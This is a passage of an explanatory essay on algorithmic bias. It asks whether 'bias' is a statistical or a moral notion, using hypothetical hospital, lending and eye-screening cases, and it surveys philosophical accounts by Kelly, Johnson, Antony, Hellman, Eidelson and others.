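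*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) represents suspected biases as probabilities in a program, such as a 10 percent chance that a lender rejects a creditworthy applicant from a poor neighbourhood. These probabilities come from background knowledge or from a small subset of cases with both biased and correct labels. When a program has to learn both the probabilities and the predictions from biased labels alone, different combinations can fit those labels equally well.

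Even a good experiment doesn't answer every question about causes. Suppose researchers send each of many employers one application, under either a man's or a woman's name, and the reply rate is 30 percent for both. The name may have made no difference to any employer, or 30 percent of the employers may reply only to men and another 30 percent only to women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that causal models can predict the same results for every such experiment and still give different answers about what would have happened to the same individual in another group.

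Even complete knowledge of the causes wouldn't settle the moral question. Suppose everyone in town accepts that past discrimination put B's members in damp houses and that the damp made them ill. One resident might think the town owes them repairs, and another might think that only the people who discriminated owe them anything. A better blood test wouldn't resolve their disagreement, and neither would more evidence about the cost of repairs.

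### Do unfair causes disappear when the model is used?

Jones and colleagues suggest a shortcut, which they call simplistic, for judging whether a causal path is fair. The developer imagines an unbiased setting in which people will use the model and asks whether the path would still exist there. If not, the path is probably unfair. Under their framework, the developer also considers whether the path has a known biological mechanism and whether a medical ethicist would approve of using the information.

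The shortcut works well for the labels taken from radiologists' reports. If software misread the Spanish reports, its errors are not part of the patients' illness, and a hospital that makes its own diagnoses has no reason to reproduce them. A model that learned the errors would be both inaccurate and unfair.

In the hospital example, the damp houses will still be standing when the hospital uses its model. So if the setting is the real town, the path from group to illness remains, and there is no reason under the rule to call it unfair. The hospital should use that path when deciding whom to test, because members of B are at greater risk, but this doesn't make the housing fair. By the same rule, discrimination by employers would count as unfair in a model of who finds work only if someone expected the employers to stop.

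A cause can also disappear without having been unfair. If a flu outbreak reaches A's side of town first, the training data will overstate A's later risk, though nobody has wronged A or B. In the osteoporosis example, Jones and colleagues classify the use of age as fair but add that developers must consider whether the new hospitals use the same diagnostic criteria. If they don't, the path disappears and would count as unfair under the rule, even though the original doctors did nothing differently.

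The word "unbiased" in the rule could exclude the damp houses, but only if the developer has already decided that they are unfair. Jones and Glocker make this judgement explicit. They have an expert mark each path as fair or unfair, and they define the fairest model as the one that would classify best on a possibly hypothetical dataset without the unfair paths. The definition is coherent, but it takes the moral judgement as an input. It can also be a poor basis for the hospital's planning. If the expert marks the damp housing as unfair, the hypothetical town has 100 ill people in B, and a hospital that planned its tests for that town would be unprepared for the other 100.

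## Is bias a technical or a moral notion? The argument premise by premise

The hospital's files are complete and correct, and they show that members of B have twice the risk of members of A. A model trained on those files predicts a risk of 20 percent for B and 10 percent for A. According to the following argument, whether this makes the model biased is a moral question.

1. To call something biased is to say that it departs systematically from a standard.
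2. A model that correctly reproduces accurate, representative data departs from no statistical standard.
3. So if the disparity it has learned is bias, the standard must be of another kind.
4. The standard in dispute says which disparities ought not to exist, or which ones people ought not to act on.
5. That is a moral question.

Step 3 follows from the first two, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other premises or refuse to call the disparity bias. The argument applies only to accurate data. It doesn't cover the clinic's files, which put B's risk at 40 percent when it was 20 percent, because we can recognize that error without taking a moral view.

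Two simpler cases help to test premise 1. One is a loaded die that lands on six in a quarter of its throws instead of a sixth. The other is a prejudiced football referee who penalises the visitors for tackles he allows from the home team. Almost everybody would call both biased, so anyone defining bias should cover both or explain why one is left out.

### Departure from any standard

Danks and London accept premise 1 almost as it stands. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, where the Pittsburgh car also appears, they use "bias" in an older, neutral sense for any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or other. The same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8 percent of US aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the share of women in the population,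 so both show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on what caused the gap. Danks and London think a gap that disadvantages women is more likely to come from discrimination, given the history of American workplaces, but they don't rule out that men have been wronged in speech pathology.

By this definition, the die departs from a standard of equal chances for its six faces, and the referee from a standard of impartiality between the teams. The hospital's model matches the true rates, but it may still depart from a moral standard, depending on which moral standard the speaker has in mind.

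But everything departs systematically from some standard. A home fan may think that a good referee favours the home team, and by that standard an impartial referee is biased. Danks and London partly concede this when they write that a bare accusation of bias is uninformative, because it leaves out which norm the algorithm departs from and whether the departure is objectionable all things considered. Their definition still doesn't explain why the fan's complaint is silly.

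They also doubt that an unbiased model is always possible. Suppose group membership helps predict the disease, but the law forbids the hospital to use it. A model that uses it breaks the law, while a model that ignores it and has no other feature predicts 15 percent for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. Someone could call either model biased, and no third model would satisfy both standards.

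Danks and London even describe a case for choosing statistical bias. A program that allocates health care affects how healthy people will be, so its developers might train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the existing one. This makes sense if the data record who received care in the past. Doing the same with the hospital's label, which records illness, would backfire because members of B would miss tests they need.

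### Departure from a genuine norm

*Bias* (2022), by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, offers a stricter version of premise 1, treating objectionable biases as systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. The norm has to be genuine, so the home fan's wishes don't count. The referee is biased in this pejorative sense because he breaks a norm of impartiality that binds referees. Kelly also recognises an innocent sense of the word, as a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. The die departs from the standard set by a fair die, but calling it biased doesn't criticise it.

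The account explains why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations. Johnson (2024) counts this among the account's strengths in *Varieties of Bias*, a survey of philosophical theories. People judge others by the norms they take to be genuine, so someone who thinks a hospital must give both groups the same figure will call the 10 and 20 percent model biased, while someone who thinks predictions must match the facts will call the 15 percent model biased. Each will also find nothing wrong with their own views, because they examine them by the same norms.

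But some systematic departures from norms don't seem to be biases. Johnson gives the example of always mispronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule. Whenever a defender steps sideways into an attacker's path, the referee calls a foul on the attacker, though under the rules the defender committed it. He does this to both teams equally often. He departs systematically from the rules, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly answers such examples by saying that he is offering an explication, a sharpened concept that may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks that counting systematic mistakes in logic as bias goes well beyond the margins.

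Kelly could also appeal to the fact that many typical biases break a symmetry by treating like cases differently. A definition that required this would exclude the muddled referee, who treats the teams alike, but it would also exclude a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everybody, the statistician's standard example of bias. I don't think one definition can exclude the referee and include the scale, because a statistician compares a result with the truth, while someone who complains about a referee compares how he treats the two sides.

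Symmetry doesn't settle the hospital's case either. Healthy members of A and B are alike in health, but the model gives one twice the other's risk. They differ in their housing, which is why their chances of illness differed. The reviewer points out that the requirement is to treat *relevantly* similar cases similarly. A judge who convicts on overwhelming evidence and acquits without it treats defendants differently but isn't biased. So somebody has to decide which similarities are relevant before applying the requirement.

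The reviewer also objects that following misleading evidence isn't bias. People once believed that the sun goes round the earth because that is how it looks, and they were wrong without being biased, though on Kelly's account they departed from a norm of truth or accuracy. The reviewer answers that truth is an aim, and that the norm for believers is to follow their evidence. This is persuasive for people, since we want to know, among other things, whether to criticise them, but it works badly for models. The model trained on the clinic's files fits its data perfectly and still overstates B's risk by 20 points. If following the evidence were the only norm, a model that fitted its data could never be biased, and there would be no such thing as sampling bias.

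Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has an innocent sense. Johnson presents Kelly's account as one on which all bias is bad. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, suspects that the word has no innocent sense. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) resists this suggestion. If Berker is right, "biased die" is either a misuse of the word or a criticism. It could be a criticism, since a loaded die is a bad die for a game of chance, but nobody thinks the die has done something immoral. So even if every charge of bias were a criticism, we would need a further argument to show that the criticism is moral.

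### An assumption that goes beyond the evidence

The philosophers Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson defend an account on which premise 1 is false, because a bias need not depart from anything. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022) starts from the point that any finite amount of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, which philosophers call underdetermination. For example, a drawing of a disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could depict a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat disc with shading. People see a bump because the human visual system assumes that light comes from above. On this account, a bias is an assumption of this kind, which the evidence alone doesn't establish but which reduces the possible conclusions to a manageable number.

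This generalises the inductive bias of machine learning, and Johnson names Tom Mitchell's 1980 work as perhaps the closest precursor. It also covers prejudice. In Johnson's example, three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thinking. The second sincerely believes in equality, but Mary somehow seems unsuitable to them. The third is a program trained on past students' careers. All three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so they share a bias, although only the first would state it as a belief.

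Johnson (2020), in *On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, shows how a program can have such a bias without containing a stereotype. The program classifies a person as good or bad with computers by finding the five people closest in age in its training data and taking a majority vote. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, it will classify a new older person as bad with them too, although no line of its code mentions old people. Johnson gives three ways the data could have come to show this pattern. The programmer might have collected the data at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media (sampling bias). A prejudiced person might have labelled the data (measurement bias). Or older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society treats them (reflected inequality).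 The program works the same way in all three cases.

Johnson holds that bias exists wherever induction does. On this view, every model that predicts anything about a new patient is biased, including the hospital's model and the one that predicts 15 percent for everybody. Johnson accepts this and adds that the account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. The five-step argument can then be restated with "bad bias" in place of "bias" throughout, which makes premise 1 plausible again and leaves the other steps unchanged.

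Johnson's main reason for using the word so broadly is that if bias were always a fault, the ideal reasoner would have no biases, and such a reasoner couldn't learn from experience at all. I don't find this decisive, because someone who prefers the narrower meaning can agree that reasoners need assumptions and call the harmless ones "assumptions" rather than "biases".

Antony proposes telling good biases from bad ones by looking at the environment in which they operate. Polls may support generalisations such as "women want to be mothers", but in Antony's view these are true only because injustice has deformed the reality they describe. By this reasoning, the fault in the hospital example would lie with the damp houses and not with the model. Antony also warns that when someone asks why a university has so few women scientists, answering that women want to be mothers suggests that this desire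 is a fixed part of their nature. A hospital leaflet saying that members of B are prone to the disease would have the same effect unless it mentioned the housing.

The environment can't be the whole answer. A doctor and a landlord in the same town may both know that B's members are ill more often. The doctor tests them first, while the landlord refuses to rent to them because ill tenants tend to fall behind with the rent. Both rely on the same accurate fact in the same unjust environment, but most people would object only to the landlord. The explanation has to include what each of them does with the fact.

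Johnson's other example is an evaluator called Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and avoids any information about gender. Women score lower on average. Johnson argues that if women's unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and their rejections, Dr. R's method could still amount to gender bias. The scores have a measurement bias if they understate how well women would do in the programme. If they predict women's success correctly, the objection has to be that the unequal preparation was unfair, or that Dr. R shouldn't let it decide who gets in.

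The account is less successful with the other two test cases. A die makes no inferences. Antony calls a bent coin biased because it has a tendency, which is correct but has nothing to do with underdetermination. Suppose the referee sees the home team's foul clearly, knows the rule and waves play on. The evidence leaves nothing open, but he is still biased. *In Defense of Bias* objects more generally that many typical biases are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Antony can call the referee's fault a bias of interest, a leaning towards the result he wants. But this is a second notion of bias, which Antony treats separately because the facts do nothing to constrain such biases.

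Johnson suggests that the rival accounts converge in cases like Buridan's ass, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. If the donkey always goes left, it breaks a symmetry, as Kelly's account requires, and it also resolves a choice that the evidence leaves open. This fits the referee's case less well, because there the evidence settles the matter.

| Account | Loaded die | Prejudiced referee | Model giving A 10% and B 20% |
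|---|---|---|---|
| Danks and London | Biased relative to equal chances | Biased relative to impartiality | Not biased relative to the true rates; otherwise it depends on the standard |
| Kelly | Biased in the innocent sense | Biased in the pejorative sense | Objectionably biased only if it breaks a genuine norm |
| Johnson and Antony | Biased only in having a tendency | Biased, though by what he wants more than by what he infers | Biased, like every model that generalises; whether badly is a further question |

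Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a definition of every use of the word "bias", but it describes well what people mean when they complain about bias. Under all three accounts, condemning the hospital's model requires appealing to a norm.

### Which statistical standard?

Premise 2 seems obvious until one asks which statistical standard it means. For a group $g$, one can compare the average prediction with the truth, or one can compare the predictions for the two groups:

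$$\text{error}_g=E[\hat y\mid g]-P(y=1\mid g),\qquad \text{gap}=E[\hat y\mid B]-E[\hat y\mid A].$$

| The hospital's files | Predictions for A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who visited the clinic | 10% and 40% | 0 | +20 points | 30 points |
| Everybody, with missed diagnoses | 9% and 9% | −1 point | −11 points | 0 |
| Everybody, correctly diagnosed | 10% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |

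The model trained on complete files has no error and a gap of 10 points. Premise 2 holds if "statistical standard" means agreement with the truth, but fails if it means equality between groups or agreement with their shares of the population. Danks and London used the looser meaning when they called the share of women in aerospace engineering a statistical bias. By that measure, the town's list of ill people is also biased, because B makes up half of the town but two thirds of the list. Accurate files are also biased under Jones and Glocker's definition, which requires that the group add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known.

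Someone could use any of these to reject premise 2, but wouldn't gain much. Anyone can calculate the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that it should be zero. A critic of the model has to give a reason for wanting it to be zero, and premise 4 is about that reason. Premise 2 is clearer when read narrowly, as a claim about the truth of what the model predicts.

A deeper objection is that no bias is purely technical, because people's values have already shaped the question the algorithm is built to answer. Fazelpour and Danks reject what they call the neutrality thesis, that an algorithm, like a hammer, has no values and only its users can be judged ethically. Developers train an algorithm to do well on some measure, and whoever chose the measure decided which kinds of performance matter. The choice of label has similar effects. If a university defines success as first-year grades, and minority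 students face extra difficulties in their first year, admissions based on the predictions may put those students at a disadvantage that using second-year grades would avoid. Fazelpour and Danks add that different values almost always lead to different algorithms, even though politicians with different values can sometimes agree on a policy.

The hospital can't avoid such choices. Suppose it decides that missing an ill person is five times as bad as testing a healthy one. It should then test everybody whose risk is above one in six, which means all of B and none of A. If it decides that missing an ill person is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to one in eleven, and it should test the whole town. The predictions are the same in both cases, so whether A gets any tests depends on how the hospital weighs the two mistakes.

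So value judgements go into every model, but it doesn't follow that every bias is a moral matter. Once somebody has chosen the population and the label, the size of the error is a factual question, as it was with the clinic's files. The objection also doesn't help anyone avoid the argument's conclusion, because if all bias were moral, bias in a model trained on accurate data would be moral too.

### Can an algorithm be biased, or only its data?

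Premise 2 describes a model that "correctly reproduces" its data, which suggests that any fault must lie in the data or the world. Researchers argued about this publicly in June 2020, after PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", as The Gradient records, and that the same system would make everyone look African if its training pictures came from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to the focus on data. Last Week in AI quotes a talk in which Gebru said that fairness is also about society.

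LeCun was right that the data mattered. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, an analysis of part of the training set found far more White women and men than Black women. PULSE's makers also blamed the data, and *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that when they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent. But many different faces look the same once they are blurred enough. This is underdetermination again, and no dataset removes it. The developers still have to decide what the program should do when several faces fit the blurred image, such as showing the most likely one, showing several, or showing none.

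Part of the disagreement was about what "algorithm" means. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) separates several meanings. Calling an algorithm biased sounds absurd if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, but a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of face recognition, can obviously be biased. Stinson uses an intermediate meaning, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

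Alphabetical order is the simplest example. It does no harm when conference staff use it to divide people among registration desks. During the pandemic, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of White people. The boards used no training data and their list of names was accurate, so they could not have removed the bias by correcting the data.

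Stinson's second example, a method called k-means, comes from machine learning itself. It sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by placing the centres as close to the points as possible overall. If one group is large and spread out and another is small and far away, both centres can end up in the large group. For example, a health service might have money for two clinics on a straight road with a village of 50 households at its start, another of 50 at 10 kilometres and one of 5 at 20 kilometres. If it puts a clinic in each large village, the total distance from homes to their nearest clinic is 50 kilometres, all of it travelled by the five outlying households. If it puts one in the small village instead, the total is at least 500. A planner who minimises total distance will therefore always leave out the small village, even if the map shows every household correctly.

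Stinson's example of the 2020 British school-leaving exams is closer to the hospital case. After the exams were cancelled, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to match each school's past results. Grades at private schools rose on average, while grades at state schools in poor neighbourhoods fell. A pupil at a school that had never produced a top grade couldn't get one. Stinson argues that the fault lay in tying individual grades so closely to a school's history, not in the data, which included every school's record. Part of this was an ordinary statistical mistake, because a school's first brilliant pupil is unlikely but possible. The rest of the complaint, that a grade should reflect what a pupil has achieved and not what earlier pupils did, would stand even if the predictions were good on average.

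These cases refute the claim that only data can be biased, but not the five-step argument. Premise 2 doesn't apply when an algorithm distorts accurate data. In the Toronto and clinic examples, the rule does what its users asked, and the objection is that it gives some people too little. That objection depends on a view about what those people are owed, as does the objection to the hospital's model.

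### Keeping the word for errors

One can also reject step 3 by refusing to call an accurate disparity "bias". The example of the loaded die makes this appealing. An accurate record of 1,200 throws will show about 300 sixes, where a fair die would give about 200. We would call the die biased, but not the record. By the same reasoning, the town is unjust, but there is nothing wrong with the hospital's files or its model. We could then keep "bias" for statistical error and call everything else injustice.

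This would make it clearer who has to act, since a data team can look for missed diagnoses but can't fix damp housing. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* cites arguments that focusing on debiasing datasets and algorithms tends to draw attention away from other, possibly more serious harms. If people describe damp housing as a bias in the data, someone may change the data without repairing the housing.

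However, the proposal has a drawback, because "unbiased" sounds like approval. A landlord who used accurate figures to turn away members of B could advertise the system as unbiased, and many people would take that to mean it was fair. The narrow meaning would be safe only if people stopped hearing "unbiased" as praise, and nobody can bring that about by redefining the word.

The narrow meaning also excludes some biases that involve no error. Suppose an employer chooses ten times between a man and a woman who are equally good candidates, and picks the man every time. None of the choices is a mistake about who is better, because neither candidate is. Yet the pattern is as clear a case of bias as the referee's. "Discrimination" would be a better substitute for "bias" here than "injustice", which also covers unpaid wages and wrongful imprisonment and so doesn't identify what is wrong with this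 employer in particular.

Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025) would object to the substitution for another reason. Their paper, *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, draws on Kelly's work to argue that all wrongful discrimination shares the flaw of being biased. If "bias" meant only statistical error, their account could not explain wrongful discrimination based on accurate statistics.

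So people lose more than a word, although they could manage without it. The hospital would still have to ask whether acting on the disparity is unjust, which is the same moral question in different words.

### Is the remaining standard a moral one?

Premise 4 combines two standards that can conflict: whether a difference ought to exist, and whether someone ought to act on it. B's higher rate of illness ought not to exist, but the hospital ought to act on it by testing B first, while the landlord ought not to act on it. The answer to "is this model biased?" can therefore depend on how the same predictions are used. Fazelpour and Danks make the same point about the university. A model that harms minority students when the university uses it for admissions might help them if the university used exactly the same code to decide whom to support.

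The most direct objection to premise 5 is that the standard may be legal. Danks and London describe algorithms that match the facts but deviate from the law because they use legally protected information. A lawyer can often establish this without taking a moral position, so the question isn't moral for someone who means "illegal" by "biased", and premise 5 needs that exception. But the exception is narrow. Lopez noted that the main anti-discrimination statutes don't protect people from discrimination for being poor. If B were the town's poor, anyone who called the landlord's policy biased would need a standard from outside the law, and so would anyone who thought the law should change.

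Another objection is that Kelly's genuine norms include norms of good reasoning as well as moral ones. Munch and Steglich-Petersen argue that the common wrong in discrimination need not be a "first-order moral wrong", and describe bias as a normative mistake in a more general sense. The objection seems right for an employer who ignores excellent references from members of B, because ignoring evidence is bad reasoning whatever one thinks about fairness. But it doesn't apply to the hospital's model, which makes no mistake about the evidence. If the model breaks a norm, that norm must concern how to treat people.

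Even a justified charge of bias doesn't settle what somebody should have done, because they may have had a good enough reason for a biased decision. Kelly allows that morality can sometimes require a person to be biased. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a hostage unless the home team wins. A referee who gives the home team a false penalty is biased by the norms of refereeing, but most people would forgive him.

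People who agree that the question is moral may still answer it differently, and so disagree about what counts as bias. Danks and London discuss self-driving cars that must distribute risk between passengers and people outside. If the car gives its passengers priority, somebody who thinks all lives count equally will call it biased, but somebody who thinks passengers may come first won't. They also describe a case that is hard even for people who agree on the principle. Suppose everybody accepts that gender is irrelevant to job performance, but gender is correlated with a trait that is relevant and hard to measure. An employer who uses gender as a proxy for that trait relies on something that ought not to matter to estimate something that should. Danks and London don't claim to know whether this is permissible.

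## Which disparities are unjust? Rival moral and legal standards

If the five-step argument is right, anyone who calls an accurate disparity "bias" is making a moral claim, which people with other views of justice may reject. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose algorithm approves a smaller share of applicants from an ethnic minority than from the majority, which widens the wealth gap between them. The disparity disappears when comparing only applicants with similar incomes, assets, education and credit histories. But discrimination and other injustices in education, housing and work have left the minority worse off on all four measures and less likely to repay a loan.

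Suppose the bank sorts 1,000 applicants from each group by financial record, then lends to everyone with a strong record and no one with a weak one.

| Group | Strong record | Weak record | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Minority | 400 | 600 | 40% |

In both groups, 95 percent of people with strong records would repay, and 70 percent of those with weak records would. The groups' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, yet two applicants with the same record always get the same decision.

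Some philosophers would object to the comparison itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think of race as a social position that partly consists in having fewer opportunities, so on their view controlling for income removes part of what it means to belong to the minority. Others think one can still study the effect of race through the signals of it that a decision-maker receives. Even someone who accepts the comparison has to decide whether the unequal records make the refusals unjust.

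### What theories of justice imply for the bank

Theories of distributive justice concern how a society should share out wealth, opportunities or well-being. Muralidharan and colleagues describe most of the following views.

| View | What matters |
|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian | Any inequality is wrong, all things considered |
| Moderate egalitarian | Any inequality is wrong in one respect, but other gains can outweigh it |
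| Luck egalitarian | Inequality is unjust if it comes from people's circumstances and not from their choices |
| Prioritarian | A benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it |
| Sufficientarian | The worst off have priority only while they are below some threshold of having enough |
| Classical liberal | Justice allows large inequalities but supports a social safety net |
| Libertarian | A distribution is unjust only if it results from wrongful force, theft or deception |

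A strong egalitarian would condemn the bank for widening the gap in wealth. A moderate one would count the wider gap as a fault but also consider what the bank's caution achieves, such as keeping depositors' money safe. The bank could equalise the approval rates by turning away 300 majority applicants with strong records. Either kind of egalitarian, if they care about those rates, would have to call this an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody.

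Luck egalitarians want to know how each loan applicant came to have a weak record. The algorithm has only the records, so it treats someone who lost jobs to discrimination the same as someone who gambled away a good salary. For luck egalitarians, a person who spent their savings on treatment for an inherited illness has as good a complaint as the victim of discrimination. But most of them direct such complaints at the state, so the bank may have done nothing wrong even if its applicants deserve compensation.

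A prioritarian would judge extra lending by its effects on the borrowers, giving more weight to those who end up worst off. Suppose the bank makes 100 extra loans to minority applicants with weak records, and about 70 repay and 30 default. If each successful loan improves someone's life by 10 units and each default makes one worse by 20, the gains total 700 and the losses 600. A utilitarian, who counts all gains and losses equally, would favour the loans. A prioritarian who gives the defaulters' losses one and a half times the weight would count them as 900 and oppose the loans. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, considers a similar possibility, in which a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria and many of the new borrowers face foreclosure or bankruptcy, leaving them worse off than if they had never borrowed.

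A sufficientarian would distinguish a mortgage for a family in unfit housing from a loan for a second car. Classical liberals would often agree, although they support a safety net because they think people need one to be free or to escape domination by others.

Libertarians would probably side with the bank, since refusing a loan involves neither force nor fraud. But they also care about how people acquired what they have. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that some wealth in the United States comes from slavery, from violent intimidation and from laws that kept Black people out of markets. A libertarian can call the resulting inequality unjust, though returning stolen wealth would be a more natural remedy than lending to people who may default.

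Only an egalitarian can criticize the bank just by comparing how the two groups fare. People who hold the other views need to know how much the borrowers already have, why their records are weak, or what a loan would do for them. The bank's data show income and assets, but not what caused a weak record or how a loan would change the borrower's life.

### Carrying an injustice forward

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020) starts from how the bank treats a particular applicant, given what others have already done to that person. Hellman distinguishes injustices that make data inaccurate, such as a sexist manager's performance reviews, from injustices that data record correctly. Better measurement can address the biased reviews, but it doesn't help someone who really does earn less because of discrimination. Applied to the bank, Hellman's argument runs as follows.

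1. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the harm worse.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
3. The bank refuses some applicants because of weak records that discrimination caused, and the refusal adds to the harm.
4. So the bank has a moral reason not to refuse them.

Hellman introduces premise 1 with Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abused women are more likely to die during the term of a policy, so an insurer that prices risk accurately charges Amy more. The abuse now also costs her money, and the insurer has used it as the reason for the higher price. Hellman extends the idea to Aliyah, who lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. An employer who turns her down is responding to her lack of skills and may know nothing about her school.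 Hellman still thinks the employer bears some responsibility, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schooling in its society was unequal.

Premise 2 gives only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Hellman doesn't think, for example, that people must stay with an abusive partner just because the partner was once a victim of abuse too. But Hellman does think that Amy's insurer should charge her the ordinary rate and spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose business to cheaper rivals, so a law may be necessary. According to a 2015 article that Hellman cites, 42 US states banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. For jobs and loans, Hellman allows that the principle might help only people who fall just short of the usual standard.

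To illustrate premise 3, Hellman imagines Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminate against Black applicants. A lender knows that using income excludes many people like him, so it has a machine-learning system find other predictors. The system selects credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Decisions based on the new predictors may therefore still reflect the same injustice. Hellman wants researchers to search deliberately for predictors that reflect it less, and thinks they may find some.

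The lender usually can't prove why Darnell's salary is low. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely it is that injustice caused the low salary, the stronger the reason not to refuse him.

Eidelson objects to the part of premise 1 that counts the effects of an injustice as well as the injustice itself. Suppose a prison denies early release to people who score high on a test for violent tendencies, and one prisoner scores high because of abuse in childhood. The prison would care about violent tendencies even if nobody had ever abused a child, so it is hard to see how it has involved itself in the abuse. The bank is in the same position, since people with low incomes would have more trouble repaying even in a just society. Eidelson thinks Amy's case feels different because an insurer that puts a price on abuse seems to accept it as a fact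 of life. According to Eidelson, Hellman replies that the wrong doesn't depend on what the action expresses, and that the two of them may simply have different intuitions.

Another possibility is that the intuitions are sound but Hellman has misidentified their source. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains these intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* adds that people who use algorithms to help make decisions rarely breach some versions of Hellman's duty.

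Eidelson's own objection to the bank concerns the future effects of its decisions. When inequality follows race, employers and lenders come to treat race as a sign of ability, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the damage, and stigma makes other people less sympathetic. Accurate selection keeps this pattern going. Eidelson thinks the case for breaking it up would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently.

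All of these accounts give the bank a reason to hesitate before rejecting a minority applicant who is poor because of discrimination, provided that a loan would help. They differ over less typical applicants. Hellman's principle and Eidelson's concern about the racial pattern both apply to a minority applicant who is well off but has a weak record because a lender once cheated her. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty doesn't apply, since this applicant isn't worse off than other people. A majority applicant who is poor because of an illness isn't part of the racial pattern, but Eidelson would still give the applicant's interests some extra weight because he is badly off through no fault of his own. Hellman focuses on injustice but doesn't reject a similar reason to avoid compounding misfortune.

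A critic could also argue that refusing a loan harms nobody, because it leaves the applicant no poorer. This is plausible when only one of many lenders refuses, but less so if every bank uses similar data and the applicant can't borrow anywhere.

### Who may demand that the bank change?

Muralidharan and colleagues leave open which theory of justice is correct and ask when people may press one on others. In their terms, "calling" an algorithm biased may only describe it, for example as less accurate for some groups. "Attributing" bias to it means trying to make others accept a particular view of what is objectionable, as a regulator or campaigner might. This requires that using the algorithm on everybody would be wrong in at least one respect because of its unequal accuracy. Attributing bias is therefore a moral demand, since it implies that somebody must improve the algorithm, compensate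 its victims or stop using it on everyone.

They add a public justification requirement, under which people exercising power over others may demand an action only if nobody could reasonably disagree that it is required. Demanding that people keep the Sabbath fails this test. A disagreement counts as reasonable only if it is rational and would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. They argue that without this requirement, the person making the demand is imposing their will and not merely reminding others of what morality requires.

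This could seem to rule out most laws. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that many actual disagreements rest on mistakes, and they defend some vaccine mandates on that ground. They argue that nobody can reasonably value liberty so highly as to permit a risk to others greater than that of drunk driving, and that going unvaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic posed such a risk.

The requirement is unusually broad. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, give the standard version, under which a state may act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people. Muralidharan and colleagues also apply theirs to ethics committees, activists, social media pile-ons and a person who corners a technology executive in a restaurant to complain about bias. They exempt philosophy classes and an executive's decision about her own company's product. Campaigners have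 much less power than states, so applying the requirement to them needs more defence than applying it to states.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that common definitions of algorithmic bias presuppose egalitarianism, because they count worse results for a disadvantaged group as wrong without saying why. These definitions also assume that it is always wrong to contribute to an unjust situation. Muralidharan and colleagues dispute this with the example of Taylor Swift, who may owe some of her success to prejudices that hold back other singers. Even if her ticket sales worsen an unjust inequality, it hardly seems wrong of her to sell tickets, and the right response may be to tax the profits.

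### The eye-screening cases

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors refer patients with severe or worsening damage to a specialist. In Muralidharan and colleagues' main example, trained graders find 90 percent of the patients who need a referral, a figure known as their sensitivity. An algorithm does better, but it does less well for an ethnic group called M than for other patients. A second version of the algorithm does worse for M than the graders do.

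| Found among every 100 screened patients who need a referral | Members of M | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Trained graders | 90 | 90 |
| First algorithm | 97 | 100 |
| Second algorithm | 89 | 100 |

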